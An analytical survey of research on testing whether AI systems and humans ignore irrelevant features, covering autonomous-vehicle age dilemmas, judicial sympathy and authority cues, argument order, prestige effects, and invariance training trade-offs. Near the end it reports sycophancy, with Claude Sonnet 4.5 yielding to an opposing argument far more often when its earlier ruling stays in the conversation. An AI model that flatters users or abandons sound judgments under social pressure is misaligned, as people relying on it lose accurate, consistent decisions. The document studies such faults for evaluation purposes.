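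In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They suggested that an option to "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people would describe the same policy but attract fewer votes. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features, with 843 Americans. Support for ignoring age dropped by 16 points.

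Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that "equally" is also too vague, because it rules out some ways of deciding without specifying what the car should do. They asked 102 people about an age dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial option for the car: doing nothing, choosing at random, or alternating between killing the young and the old from one accident to the next. They asked about sex and social status in the same way.

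| Impartial option in the survey | Chose it for age | Chose it for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first survey) | 77% | 98% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | 61% | 93% |
| Do nothing, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% | 90% |

The sample was only 102 people, so the 41% could easily be off by ten points, but an error of that size wouldn't close the gap. Everyone who rejected impartiality in the age dilemma wanted to save the young. Across the three dilemmas, doing nothing was the most popular impartial rule (76%), compared with random choice (67%) and alternating (61%).

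If the tester requires two-thirds of the crowd to call a feature irrelevant, age passes only on the first of the three wordings, while sex passes on all three. Age would stay out of the core set anyway because the moral theories disagree about it, but the wording could decide the outcome for social status. German law forbids weighing status, and it would probably be irrelevant under the moral theories if the consequences were the same. In Bigman and Gray's second survey, 84.7% wanted the car to ignore status, while only 73.5% of answers in the survey by Paulo and colleagues were impartial. With a threshold of 80%, status would therefore enter the core set only if the tester used Bigman and Gray's question.

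Whoever writes the survey can therefore influence what gets tested. A tester could reduce this influence by publishing several wordings in advance and requiring the feature to pass on all of them. The survey should also ask why people want impartiality. Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by De Freitas and Cikara in which people were more outraged by a car that deliberately killed members of one group than by a car that chose at random, even when the victims weren't from the group they favored. Such people may think age matters but dislike a machine selecting victims by it.

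After making 13 decisions, Moral Machine users could set a slider anywhere between saving a baby and saving an elderly person, with equal treatment in the middle. Even with this impartial option, the answers of 585,531 users leaned clearly toward the young, although for social status the most common answer was equal treatment. The sliders started at an estimate based on each user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers toward those choices. But the lean remained among people who had moved the age slider themselves.

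In a third survey, Bigman and Gray found that 89.9% of 993 people would rather allow a car that ignored all personal features than one that used age, sex and status together. This is weak evidence of what people think about age, because someone who wanted to protect children had to accept a car that also favored the rich.

### Language models in the same accidents

Researchers have often forced language models to choose in these dilemmas too. According to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models frequently refused to answer in initial testing. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) avoided refusals by starting the model's answer with words to the effect that the car "should save", and leaving the model to name one of the groups. The Moral Machine similarly gave people no option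 to decline.

Adding an answer option can change a model's answers as much as it can change a person's. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a model called clef-flash had to guess whether a girl or a boy had written phrases that contained no clue, and it answered "girl" 85% of the time. When it could answer "can't tell", it gave that answer for every such phrase. A tester who wants to know whether a model favors one age group should likewise include an option that favors neither.

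In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to choose in a car accident between killing four men inside the car and four women crossing on a red signal. It let the car continue and kill the men, explaining that swerving would mean actively targeting people. This rule was the most popular among the people Paulo and colleagues surveyed, but a single answer about sex doesn't show how the model would treat age.

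bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models, all since replaced, on at least 5,000 forced choices each. The effect of age was about 0.2 for most versions of GPT-4o and close to zero for the later versions of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.5 for people. In other words, GPT-4o spared the younger group about 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 about half the time.

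Whether that counts as a fault depends on the benchmark. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, scored 75 model configurations by their distance from the human answers,

D = √Σ(mₖ − hₖ)²,

where mₖ is the model's preference on factor k and hₖ is the human one, for nine factors including age. D fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, which Takemoto describes as better moral alignment. But a model that matched the crowd on everything else and ignored age, as German law requires, would have a distance of 0.49, while one that copied the crowd's preference for the young would score a perfect zero. Takemoto acknowledges that D measures agreement with this particular crowd, and not with a universal moral standard.

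A model that ignores age does worse on Takemoto's measure but better on the one in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). Madur gave five recent models ten moral scenarios, each in three versions that varied traits such as race, religion, age or criminal record, and counted a model as inconsistent on a scenario if its verdict changed between versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on three scenarios, or one when it reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was inconsistent on one with or without reasoning. If that scenario involved age or a criminal record, the changed verdict might have been justified, and Claude's only recorded inconsistency would not be an error.

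### What a test can still establish

Under the agreement rule, a car that always runs over the older person and a car that never considers age would get the same result, because neither would be tested on age. The older models' answers differed enough to show that leaving age out hides real differences between systems. Leaving it out also lets the manufacturer decide how the car treats age, which is the usual complaint about untested features.

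Defenders of the rule can reply that an invariance test is unsuitable for a disputed value because passing it requires equal treatment. If a car spares a child because its designers accept the fair innings argument, calling that a failure only shows that the tester disagrees with them. This seems right about grading, but a tester could still publish an ungraded measure of how strongly a system favors the young.

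The reply is weaker where a legislature has settled the dispute. A German regulator who tests whether a car weighs age is enforcing a statute, whether or not moral philosophers agree with it. The regulator could swap the positions of a child and a pensioner and check whether the car still takes the same path. A car that always stays on course would pass. A car that chooses at random between two paths would change paths about half the time, but it would do so just as often if nobody were swapped, so the changes aren't evidence of bias.

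Elsewhere, the one-way check that Fluri and colleagues used for bail could catch a narrower fault. Suppose the car is about to hit one of two adults, and the tester makes one of them older without changing anything else. The change should never lead the car to spare that person and kill the other. Supporters of life-years, fair innings and equal dignity could all accept this requirement. So could everyone in the survey by Paulo and colleagues, since nobody there chose to save the elderly person over a child.

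Both collisions in the check must be certain to kill. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a car designed to minimize deaths might otherwise avoid hitting them for that reason. The check should also leave out small children, since some philosophers think a newborn loses less by dying than a young adult does. Even with these restrictions, a car that always sacrifices the older adult would pass.

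## Sympathy, authority and advocacy in court judgments

Judges say that sympathy for a defendant shouldn't affect their rulings, but they sometimes rule as though it should. The disagreement here is within one source, whereas in the dispute over age it is between the crowd and German law. According to *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015), judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings about the people before them, and the public expects and even demands it. Jurors have had more freedom, and in 1897 an American court wrote that tears "have always been considered legitimate arguments before a jury".

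### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges (31 by the count in later papers) a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with invented briefs about one question of law. Each judge had 55 minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision.

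The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

Each judge saw only one version, so we can't tell which of them would have ruled differently on the other. But if judges uphold the decision at rate p for one defendant and q for the other, the flip rate is at least |p − q|, which was 45% in this sample. With about 16 judges per defendant, the true difference could easily be 30 points larger or smaller. The experiment could also have missed a sizable effect of the precedent, which was deliberately weak.

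*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the opposite result from the same experiment with 91 elite American law students. The students followed the precedent, and sympathy did not sway them.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced, and it behaved like the students. They tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy, but neither worked. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Posner and Saran had another AI model draft and then lightly edited.

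### A car accident

The effect of sympathy on judges may be less general than the war crimes case suggests. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, and varied which party deserved sympathy. They found no evidence that it mattered. An experiment of that size would miss a real effect of 20 points nearly two-thirds of the time, so the two results are compatible, but together they don't support an effect as large as 45 points.

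The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, some under a fixed rule and others under a looser standard. Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Judges who ignored the law would also have been right about half the time, because the correct answer depended on a detail that the researchers varied.

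This experiment has known correct answers, which makes it more informative than an invariance test. A model that is right in every version can't have been swayed by sympathy in any of them. But the correct answer is less certain under the looser standard, which leaves judges some discretion. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but accepted that some may have been legitimate uses of that discretion.

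### What judges say and what they do

Before applying the agreement rule, the tester has to decide whether to take the experts' view of sympathy from what judges say or from what they do. The simplest reading of the war crimes experiment is that the judges made a mistake. They had sworn to ignore their feelings, and they didn't cite the defendant's character as a reason. If so, the tester can include sympathy among the irrelevant features, and a model that changes its ruling in response to sympathy has a fault that some human judges share.

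Posner and Saran read this differently. In a passage that Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quoted with some amusement, they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because it lets judges depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so unless students make better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge. That doesn't follow. An experienced surgeon can be far better than a student and still wash his hands less often, and professional judges could likewise be better than students overall but worse in this one respect.

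But if the judges were showing justified mercy, a changed ruling could be correct, and GPT-4o's mistake would be that it didn't change its ruling, as with the hijab and the baseball cap.

The tester can't settle this by assuming that judges consider relevant whatever affects their decisions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Eren and Mocan in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Under that assumption, football results would be relevant to sentencing, and the agreement rule would prevent the tester from checking an AI for any bias that judges already have.

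The mercy reading also has to explain why the judges didn't state their reason. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) list a decision based only on material that the parties had a chance to answer as one element of a fair hearing, and a prosecutor can't answer a reason that the judge doesn't give.

Mercy is easier to justify in sentencing, where English judges may openly reduce a sentence for remorse or good character, than in an appeal on a point of law, where the meaning of a statute doesn't depend on how likable the defendant is. "Sympathy, in sentencing" and "sympathy, in an appeal on a point of law" should therefore be separate entries. The first is contested, but the second could well pass the agreement rule. The oath supports treating sympathy as irrelevant in such an appeal, and with consequences held fixed, this is compatible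 with all four moral theories, since even a virtue ethicist expects an appeal judge to be impartial.

Researchers could also seek a more considered view from judges than their oath or behavior provides, by showing them both versions of the appeal side by side, pointing out the difference in rulings, and asking whether it should stand. If many judges defended the difference, that would be an expert verdict that sympathy matters, and the feature would no longer belong in the core set.

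The result also depends on which experts the tester asks. Professors expected precedent to prevail and students followed it, so a panel of academics or recent graduates would probably call sympathy irrelevant with little debate. Hu and colleagues' three annotators, for example, were law graduates. Holste and Spamann argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2023) that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, plausibly apply to real courts.

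Models may resemble students for a related reason. In an April 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said AI learns from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If judges leave sympathy out of their opinions, a model that learns from those opinions is unlikely to learn to use it.

### An expert takes a side

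Models that ignore sympathy may still be swayed by authority. *AFL-Law* (2026) uses 100 cases from the Indian Supreme Court. A model judges each case from a neutral presentation, then again with a cue that an expert favors one side. The cue changed the verdict in 37% of cases for Grok 4-3 and 33% for Llama 4.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, found much smaller effects. They gave 11 models pairs of short cases that differed in a person's credentials, such as "Harvard" in place of "community college". Swapping the credentials changed 5.8% of answers across ten kinds of decision, compared with about 5% for changing punctuation or replacing a single word with a synonym. In criminal justice, the credential swap changed 2.8% of answers, or about three out of 110.

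The designs differ in two ways that could explain the gap. Basu and Chakraborty changed the prestige of a source that was already there, whereas *AFL-Law* added an endorsement of one party. Real Supreme Court cases are also likely to be closer than invented ones, and close cases flip more easily. *Generative Gap Filling* reanalyzed an experiment in which the legal scholar Choi rephrased five contested legal questions 2,000 times each for GPT-4.1. The verdict flipped on at most 3% of the rephrasings for two of the questions, but on between 28% and 52% for another two. A 37% flip rate could therefore mean a strong effect of authority in one set of cases and very little in another, depending on how often rephrasing alone flips the verdict.

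An expert's opinion can also be good evidence. Suppose a model is 55% confident that the appellant should win, and an independent expert who is right 70% of the time favors the other side. The model's confidence in the appellant should then fall to

(0.55 × 0.3) / (0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.7) = 34%,

so it should change its verdict. A court may still want its judge to ignore the endorsement, because the parties had no chance to question the expert. That makes the endorsement unfair to use rather than irrelevant, so it stays out of the core set.

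The same difficulty arises in finance. Credentials changed 22.6% of the investment recommendations that Basu and Chakraborty collected. In one example, a model's advice went from "buy" to "hold" when the source changed from a leading bank's top analyst to an amateur investor's blog. The company's figures were identical, but a cautious investor might reasonably trust the analyst's reading of them more.

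The tester could isolate the effect of prestige by using an authority from an unrelated field. If a celebrated heart surgeon thinks the tenant should win a lease dispute, his fame is not evidence about the law, and it is hard to imagine any source calling it relevant.

### When the framing contains an argument

*AFL-Law* also presented the cases in a way that favored one side. This changed the verdict in 71% of cases for GPT-5.4, 76% when GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer, and 100% for Grok 4-20-R. The five-point difference is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more likely to change its verdict. Even if the extra reasoning had affected only those five cases, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

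Whether the framing was irrelevant depends on what it contained. A favorable account may use warmer adjectives, or it may select facts and explain why they support the appellant. Warmer adjectives are a matter of wording, which is already in the core set. *FRAGILE* (2026) covers this kind of framing, which changes how vivid or value-laden the story is without changing any facts. Such framing significantly destabilized the models' decisions, including legal judgments.

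An account that supplies reasons is different, because a judge is supposed to respond to reasons. Courts hear both parties partly out of fairness and partly because doing so makes them more likely to reach the right answer. Suttle and Lillis point out that a hearing is worthless if nothing said in it could change the judge's mind. A judge who hears a good argument for the appellant and no reply may be right to rule for the appellant, and may also be right to rule for the respondent after hearing only the respondent's argument. A tester who counts this change in ruling as a fault is blaming the judge for an unfair hearing that the tester arranged.

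Grok's 100% is still alarming. An account that favors the side already winning can hardly change the verdict, so the account favoring the losing side must have changed it in every case. Some of those hundred cases must have been clear enough that a one-sided account should not have changed the verdict, so the total suggests a serious fault, even if no single changed verdict proves one.

### Four advocates and twenty model judges

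Suttle and Lillis came closer to a real hearing by giving the judge arguments from both sides. They chose 15 appeals on which the original judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote five arguments for each side of each case, once from the facts alone and once with a summary of the arguments made in court. Twenty model setups acted as judges, in about 24,000 trials.

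The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those trials, the judge's persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

A judge who ignores the arguments should let each advocate win half the time, which gives a score of 0. If one advocate always wins, the score is 0.5.

The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, in 63% to over 90% of their trials, depending on the judge. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) worries that such a system would favor whoever can afford the best advocate. He adds that nobody knows whether human judges are harder to persuade.

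A better advocate may win by finding a point that the other missed, which should count, or by putting the same point more elegantly, which arguably shouldn't. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and showed only one of them the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight matchups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so legal content made some difference, but usually a small one.

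They also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and about 90 agreements would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. If experts can't agree on which argument is better, a tester can't tell how much of the stronger advocate's success was deserved. The quality of advocacy therefore doesn't belong in the core set. Eloquence alone might qualify if the tester wrote plain and polished versions of one argument that made exactly the same points.

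A test that required judges to be indifferent to advocates would also give good scores to some poor judges. GPT-5-nano, a small model, was one of the setups least swayed by the better advocate when run with minimal reasoning, mainly because it couldn't tell the two parties' arguments apart. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which it read the arguments, its ruling changed in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had ruled at random.

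The order of the arguments is an excellent candidate for the core set. When both sides submit their arguments in writing, no moral theory or rule of fair procedure gives an advantage to the side that comes first in the file. The psychologist Andy Wills cites recent work in which the order of the evidence also influenced how human legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases.

Reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of rulings. As a baseline for chance variation, Suttle and Lillis report how often each model gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments. If that share is c, two identical runs disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), and averaging over cases of different difficulty can only lower this probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget has a c of 0.97 and changed 18% of its rulings, so chance would explain at most 6 of those 18 percentage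 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro at the larger budget has a c of 0.92 and changed 11% of its rulings, and chance could account for all 11 points. On this comparison, the effect of order is larger than chance in 15 of the 20 setups. Comparing the changes directly with 1 − c would give a higher count.

### Victims, employers and expert witnesses

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 for two effects that psychologists have found in people. People tend to think better of someone's character after that person has been wronged, and they let prestige influence unrelated judgments. Liu gave the models short cases with one detail changed between versions, and aimed for ten usable answers to each version.

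In one case, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher. A second case, about an assault, could not show this effect for two of the models because they had already given the woman the maximum score of 9 in the version without an assault.

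These ratings aren't verdicts, and courts rarely have to judge how virtuous a victim is. The victim effect matters in court mainly if it makes the victim's testimony more believable or the offender's sentence longer, so a tester would do better to measure those two effects directly.

The largest prestige effect concerned damages for employment discrimination. On average, prestigious companies had to pay between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much as ordinary ones, compared with Liu's benchmark of 3 for people. The 3.1 figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. If all ten answers were usable, removing the largest award would lower the ratio to 1.9.

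A company's prestige is also hard to separate from facts that courts may consider. A prestigious firm probably pays higher salaries, so its employees lose more when it discriminates. American courts can also consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages. Prestige could qualify as irrelevant only if both versions of the case stated the same salaries and company finances.

Liu's other two comparisons have similar problems and produced smaller effects. One model gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more in prison than a receptionist who did the same. The other models' sentences for the two differed by about three months or less, with some harsher on the doctor and others on the receptionist. A court could defend a longer sentence for the doctor, because his patients had more reason to trust him. When an expert witness came from Yale instead of Ohio State, the models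 rated a death sentence as less likely by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 for people. A witness's qualifications can legitimately affect the weight of the testimony, though few lawyers would defend a general preference for Yale.

### How much the agreement rule leaves out

The table applies the agreement rule to the main features. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public on any of them in the required form, so "likely" means that a survey would probably show that the public agrees with the other sources. A strict tester would list those features as undecided until such a survey is done.

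| Feature | Observed effect | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Likable defendant, in an appeal on a point of law | 45 points among judges; GPT-4o not swayed | Likely, if stated views count |
| Order of two written arguments | 11% to 58% of rulings changed | Likely |
| Language of the case file | Some verdicts changed in translation | Likely, if the translation is accurate |
| Expert's endorsement of one side | Up to 37% of verdicts changed | Only if it carries no evidence |
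| Presentation that favors one side | 71% to 100% of verdicts changed | Not if it adds facts or arguments |
| Quality of the advocate | Strongest beat weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials | Only if both make the same points |
| Prestige of the company | Damages 1.6 to 3.1 times as high | Only if salaries and finances are the same |

The largest effects are mostly in the rows that fail or need extra conditions. These rates come from different experiments, but the work of Suttle and Lillis allows a better comparison. In a separate experiment, they had each model decide a case on the facts, then gave it the same case again with only an argument for the opposite result. The median setup changed its ruling in about 73% of these trials, compared with 24% when they reversed the order of two opposing arguments. By that measure, a test restricted to the core set would measure about a third as much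 instability.

For the strongest models in the experiment, the two figures are much closer. The six setups of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed 7% to 19% of their rulings after a one-sided argument and 11% to 18% after a change in the order of the arguments. A tester auditing models this strong would lose little by leaving out one-sided arguments. The results would also be easier to defend, because chance is the only innocent explanation for a ruling that changes when the arguments are reordered.

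Suttle and Lillis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the opposing argument in 55% to 66% of trials when its original ruling was left in the conversation, compared with 11% to 18% when it saw the argument alone. They attribute this to sycophancy. The argument was the same both times, so its merits can't explain the difference. A tester could therefore check for this fault without deciding whether one-sided arguments are relevant.

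## Rules that ask for less than full agreement

A tester who finds full agreement too strict can either let some sources outvote others or keep full agreement but change what the sources have to agree on.

### Outvoting one source

Suppose the tester accepts any feature that at least three of the four sources call irrelevant. In the earlier example, each source cleared an irrelevant feature with probability 0.8 and a relevant one with probability 0.1. If the sources judge independently, the three-of-four rule keeps an irrelevant feature with probability

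0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.82

and admits a relevant one with probability

0.1⁴ + 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0037.

The second term in each sum covers the four ways exactly one source can fail to clear the feature. The table compares this rule with others. Its last column assumes that, for a quarter of the features, all four sources repeat one common opinion.

| Sources that must call the feature irrelevant | Irrelevant features kept, out of 40 | Chance of testing a faulty feature | Chance of admitting a given relevant feature | The same, with shared opinions |
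|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 | 56% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| The law and any two others | 29 | 77% | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| Any three | 33 | 81% | 0.37% | 2.8% |
| Any two | 39 | 86% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Any one | 40 | 87% | 34% | 28% |

If the sources err independently, requiring three of the four to agree instead of all four doubles the number of features cleared and makes a relevant feature 37 times as likely to be wrongly cleared. But if the sources share opinions, the two rules clear relevant features at almost the same rate, because most of the errors come from the common opinion and no voting rule can catch those. Full agreement would then keep about 20 irrelevant features, and the three-of-four rule would keep 33.

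The three-of-four rule does worse if just two sources always agree. If legal experts simply repeat the law, one opinion gets two votes, and no feature can reach three votes without it. A relevant feature then passes whenever that shared opinion is wrong and either the crowd or the moral theories are wrong too, which happens 1.9% of the time.

The outvoted source may also be right. In 1789 the crowd, the experts and the law could have outvoted Bentham on animal pain, and the test would then have penalized a system for considering it. In Germany, the statute on self-driving cars and the ethics commission arguably both call a victim's age irrelevant, so only one more source would have to agree for the test to treat it that way. If the crowd agreed, which could depend on how a survey was worded, the tester could fault a car for sparing a child.

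A compromise is to allow one silent source but no dissent. Suppose each source dissents on 10% of the irrelevant features and is silent on another 10% of them and on 10% of the relevant ones. The test then keeps about 25 irrelevant features and admits a relevant one only 0.05% of the time. A feature such as the judge's savings could be included once a survey confirmed that it is irrelevant, as the experts and the moral theories already imply, even if no court had ruled on it.

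### A veto for the law

Another option is to require agreement from the law and any two other sources. A Florida court could not then fail a system for considering a defendant's job, which the bail statute tells judges to do. This rule admits four fewer features than the plain three-of-four rule but almost as many relevant ones, so the reason for using it has to be the law's authority rather than its accuracy.

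The weakness of the legal veto is that the law has no clear position on many features. If the law treats only half of the irrelevant features as irrelevant, the veto leaves 18 features, while the three-of-four rule would keep 28. The tester could keep features on which the law has no position and let the law block only those it treats as relevant. Even then, a bad statute, such as one that gives a woman's testimony half the weight of a man's, could still block a feature.

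### One objector is enough

Dorner and colleagues mention the opposite rule, which enforces equal treatment whenever at least one participant thinks fairness requires it. Any participant can then add a feature to the test, even if all the others object. That would help people such as the loan applicants who want lenders to ignore their postcodes.

If a feature is tested whenever at least one source calls it irrelevant, the test covers practically all 40 irrelevant features but also about 14 of the 40 relevant ones, so about a quarter of the tested features would produce false alarms.

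If one person's agreement is enough, the rule gets looser with every additional respondent. In the survey by Lerner and colleagues, 8.5% of participants wanted equal treatment for every pair of comments they saw. A random panel of nine participants would include at least one of them 55% of the time, and a panel of 30 would include one 93% of the time. With a large enough survey, moderators would therefore have to treat almost any two comments alike, probably including the complaints that a film is "so old" and "so gay".

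### Two reports

The tester can also leave the core set as it is and publish a second report on contested features. In the first report, failures on the core set count as faults, and the tester sets the pass mark in advance. The second report has no pass mark. For each contested feature, it gives the flip rate, the noise floor and the direction of the changes, and lists which sources call the feature relevant.

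For the eleven models in the sentencing experiment, the first report would cover sex and ethnicity. The second would describe the effect of the defendant's savings without grading it, and note that English guidelines treat poverty as a possible reason for leniency.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* sorts its material in a similar way. The researchers, most of them at Meta, took 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A language model, following a policy the researchers had developed with experts, classed 1,737 pairs as needing the same response, 379 as needing different ones, and 466 as "agnostic". For agnostic pairs, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach was acceptable. The researchers scored answers to these pairs twice, once by a standard that rewards equal treatment and once by one that rewards tailoring.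 They acknowledge that the classes are open to dispute.

The main weakness of having two reports is that readers may ignore the difference between them. A newspaper could present any flip rate in the second report as proof of bias, and the developer could again complain about being judged by somebody else's morality. But a developer that expects no bad press has little reason to change anything the second report describes.

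### Agreeing on a direction

The one-way check that Fluri and colleagues used for bail also works for contested features such as a burglar's apology. With the consequences held fixed, the sources disagree about whether the apology should shorten his sentence, but none of them would lengthen it for that reason. The tester can therefore require

s(with apology) ≤ s(without apology),

where s is the sentence. A system that gives 12 months both times passes, and so does one that goes from 12 months to 10. A system that goes from 12 to 14 fails, whichever source is right.

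This still requires every source to agree, but on which changes would be wrong. An invariance test is the special case where every source rejects a change in either direction. Some verdicts will move the wrong way by chance, so the tester has to compare how often that happens in the test with how often it happens between identical runs.

In the 40-feature example, requiring full agreement excludes about 24 irrelevant features. Suppose the sources agree on a direction for 12 of them, and half of the faults push verdicts in the forbidden direction. Adding one-way tests would then raise from 56% to 68% the chance that the tests could expose at least one fault. One-way tests would still miss a system that freed every burglar who apologized, because they put no limit on changes in the permitted direction.

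A one-way test also can't replace an invariance test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper on AI systems that grade other systems' answers, proves that a good result on one kind of test guarantees nothing about the other. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), for example, researchers loosened a safety policy, and at least 99% of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. But three of the models also shifted toward "safe" when the policy merely listed the conditions for a safe verdict first.

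Sources often disagree about whether a feature should lengthen or shorten a sentence. A judge who wants to prevent crime may give a 20-year-old burglar a longer sentence than a 50-year-old, expecting the younger man to commit more burglaries if released. A judge who punishes according to blame may do the opposite, because the younger man is less mature. A university degree could likewise shorten a sentence by suggesting good prospects, or lengthen it by leaving the defendant with fewer excuses. Some features, such as religion, have no order, so they have no direction to test.

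Combined changes are also a problem, because people can't easily agree whether a record with one more theft and one fewer assault is better or worse. How to weigh different kinds of harm against each other is itself a moral dispute, so Libert and colleagues raise the stakes along only one dimension in their monotonicity measure.

### Training a model to ignore things

A developer may want to reward a model for passing these tests during training. Earlier research on image recognition showed one danger of doing so. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that networks known to overreact to irrelevant changes also ignored many relevant ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were worse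 than ordinary ones at noticing small changes that altered the correct answer.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, the classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original, correct label if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But changes within that limit can turn one digit into another. On images that people had altered by hand in this way, the classifier agreed with human readers only 12% of the time. Its designers had treated all changes within the limit as irrelevant, including some that changed the digit.

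Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a similarity measure that never makes this mistake is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This suggests that a complete account of which changes matter to moral judgment would be as hard to find as the correct verdict in every case. The core set is meant to be only a partial list, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

Wrong entries on the list can do damage in training. Dorner and colleagues trained a comment classifier on 100,000 pairs that should get the same verdict, then added 10,000 pairs that clearly shouldn't, each made up of a toxic comment and an unrelated harmless one. The average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments fell from 85.9% to 71.1%, though results varied widely between runs. Filtering out doubtful pairs with a program raised it to 79.3%. The case was deliberately extreme, but it is a reason to use a stricter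 rule for training than for finding faults.

Language models can become rigid too. Developers train them to resist sycophancy, which in practice often means ignoring the user's opinion. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with a method that targeted their reasoning accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

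Later papers disagree about how avoidable this trade-off is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which give in less to users also tend to learn less from reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) traced both behaviors to overlapping parts of the network, although the overlap varied between models and tasks. But according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the two behaviors no longer go together once a model has enough space to finish its reasoning, and justified correction becomes the larger effect. Some of the apparent rigidity may therefore come from tests that cut replies short.

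The same problem affects features such as race and sex. Wang and colleagues found that two models from 2024 scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on benchmarks that reward equal treatment, but rarely above 0.75 on the team's own benchmarks, which include questions where the right answer depends on the group. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing differences between groups. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

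A model can also pass its tests and still be biased elsewhere. The Meta researchers trained a small model to continue its answers the same way whichever group the prompt named. It did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests of bias. But when they asked it about the role of a female change-management executive, it added "gender expertise" to the job, which it hadn't done for a man.

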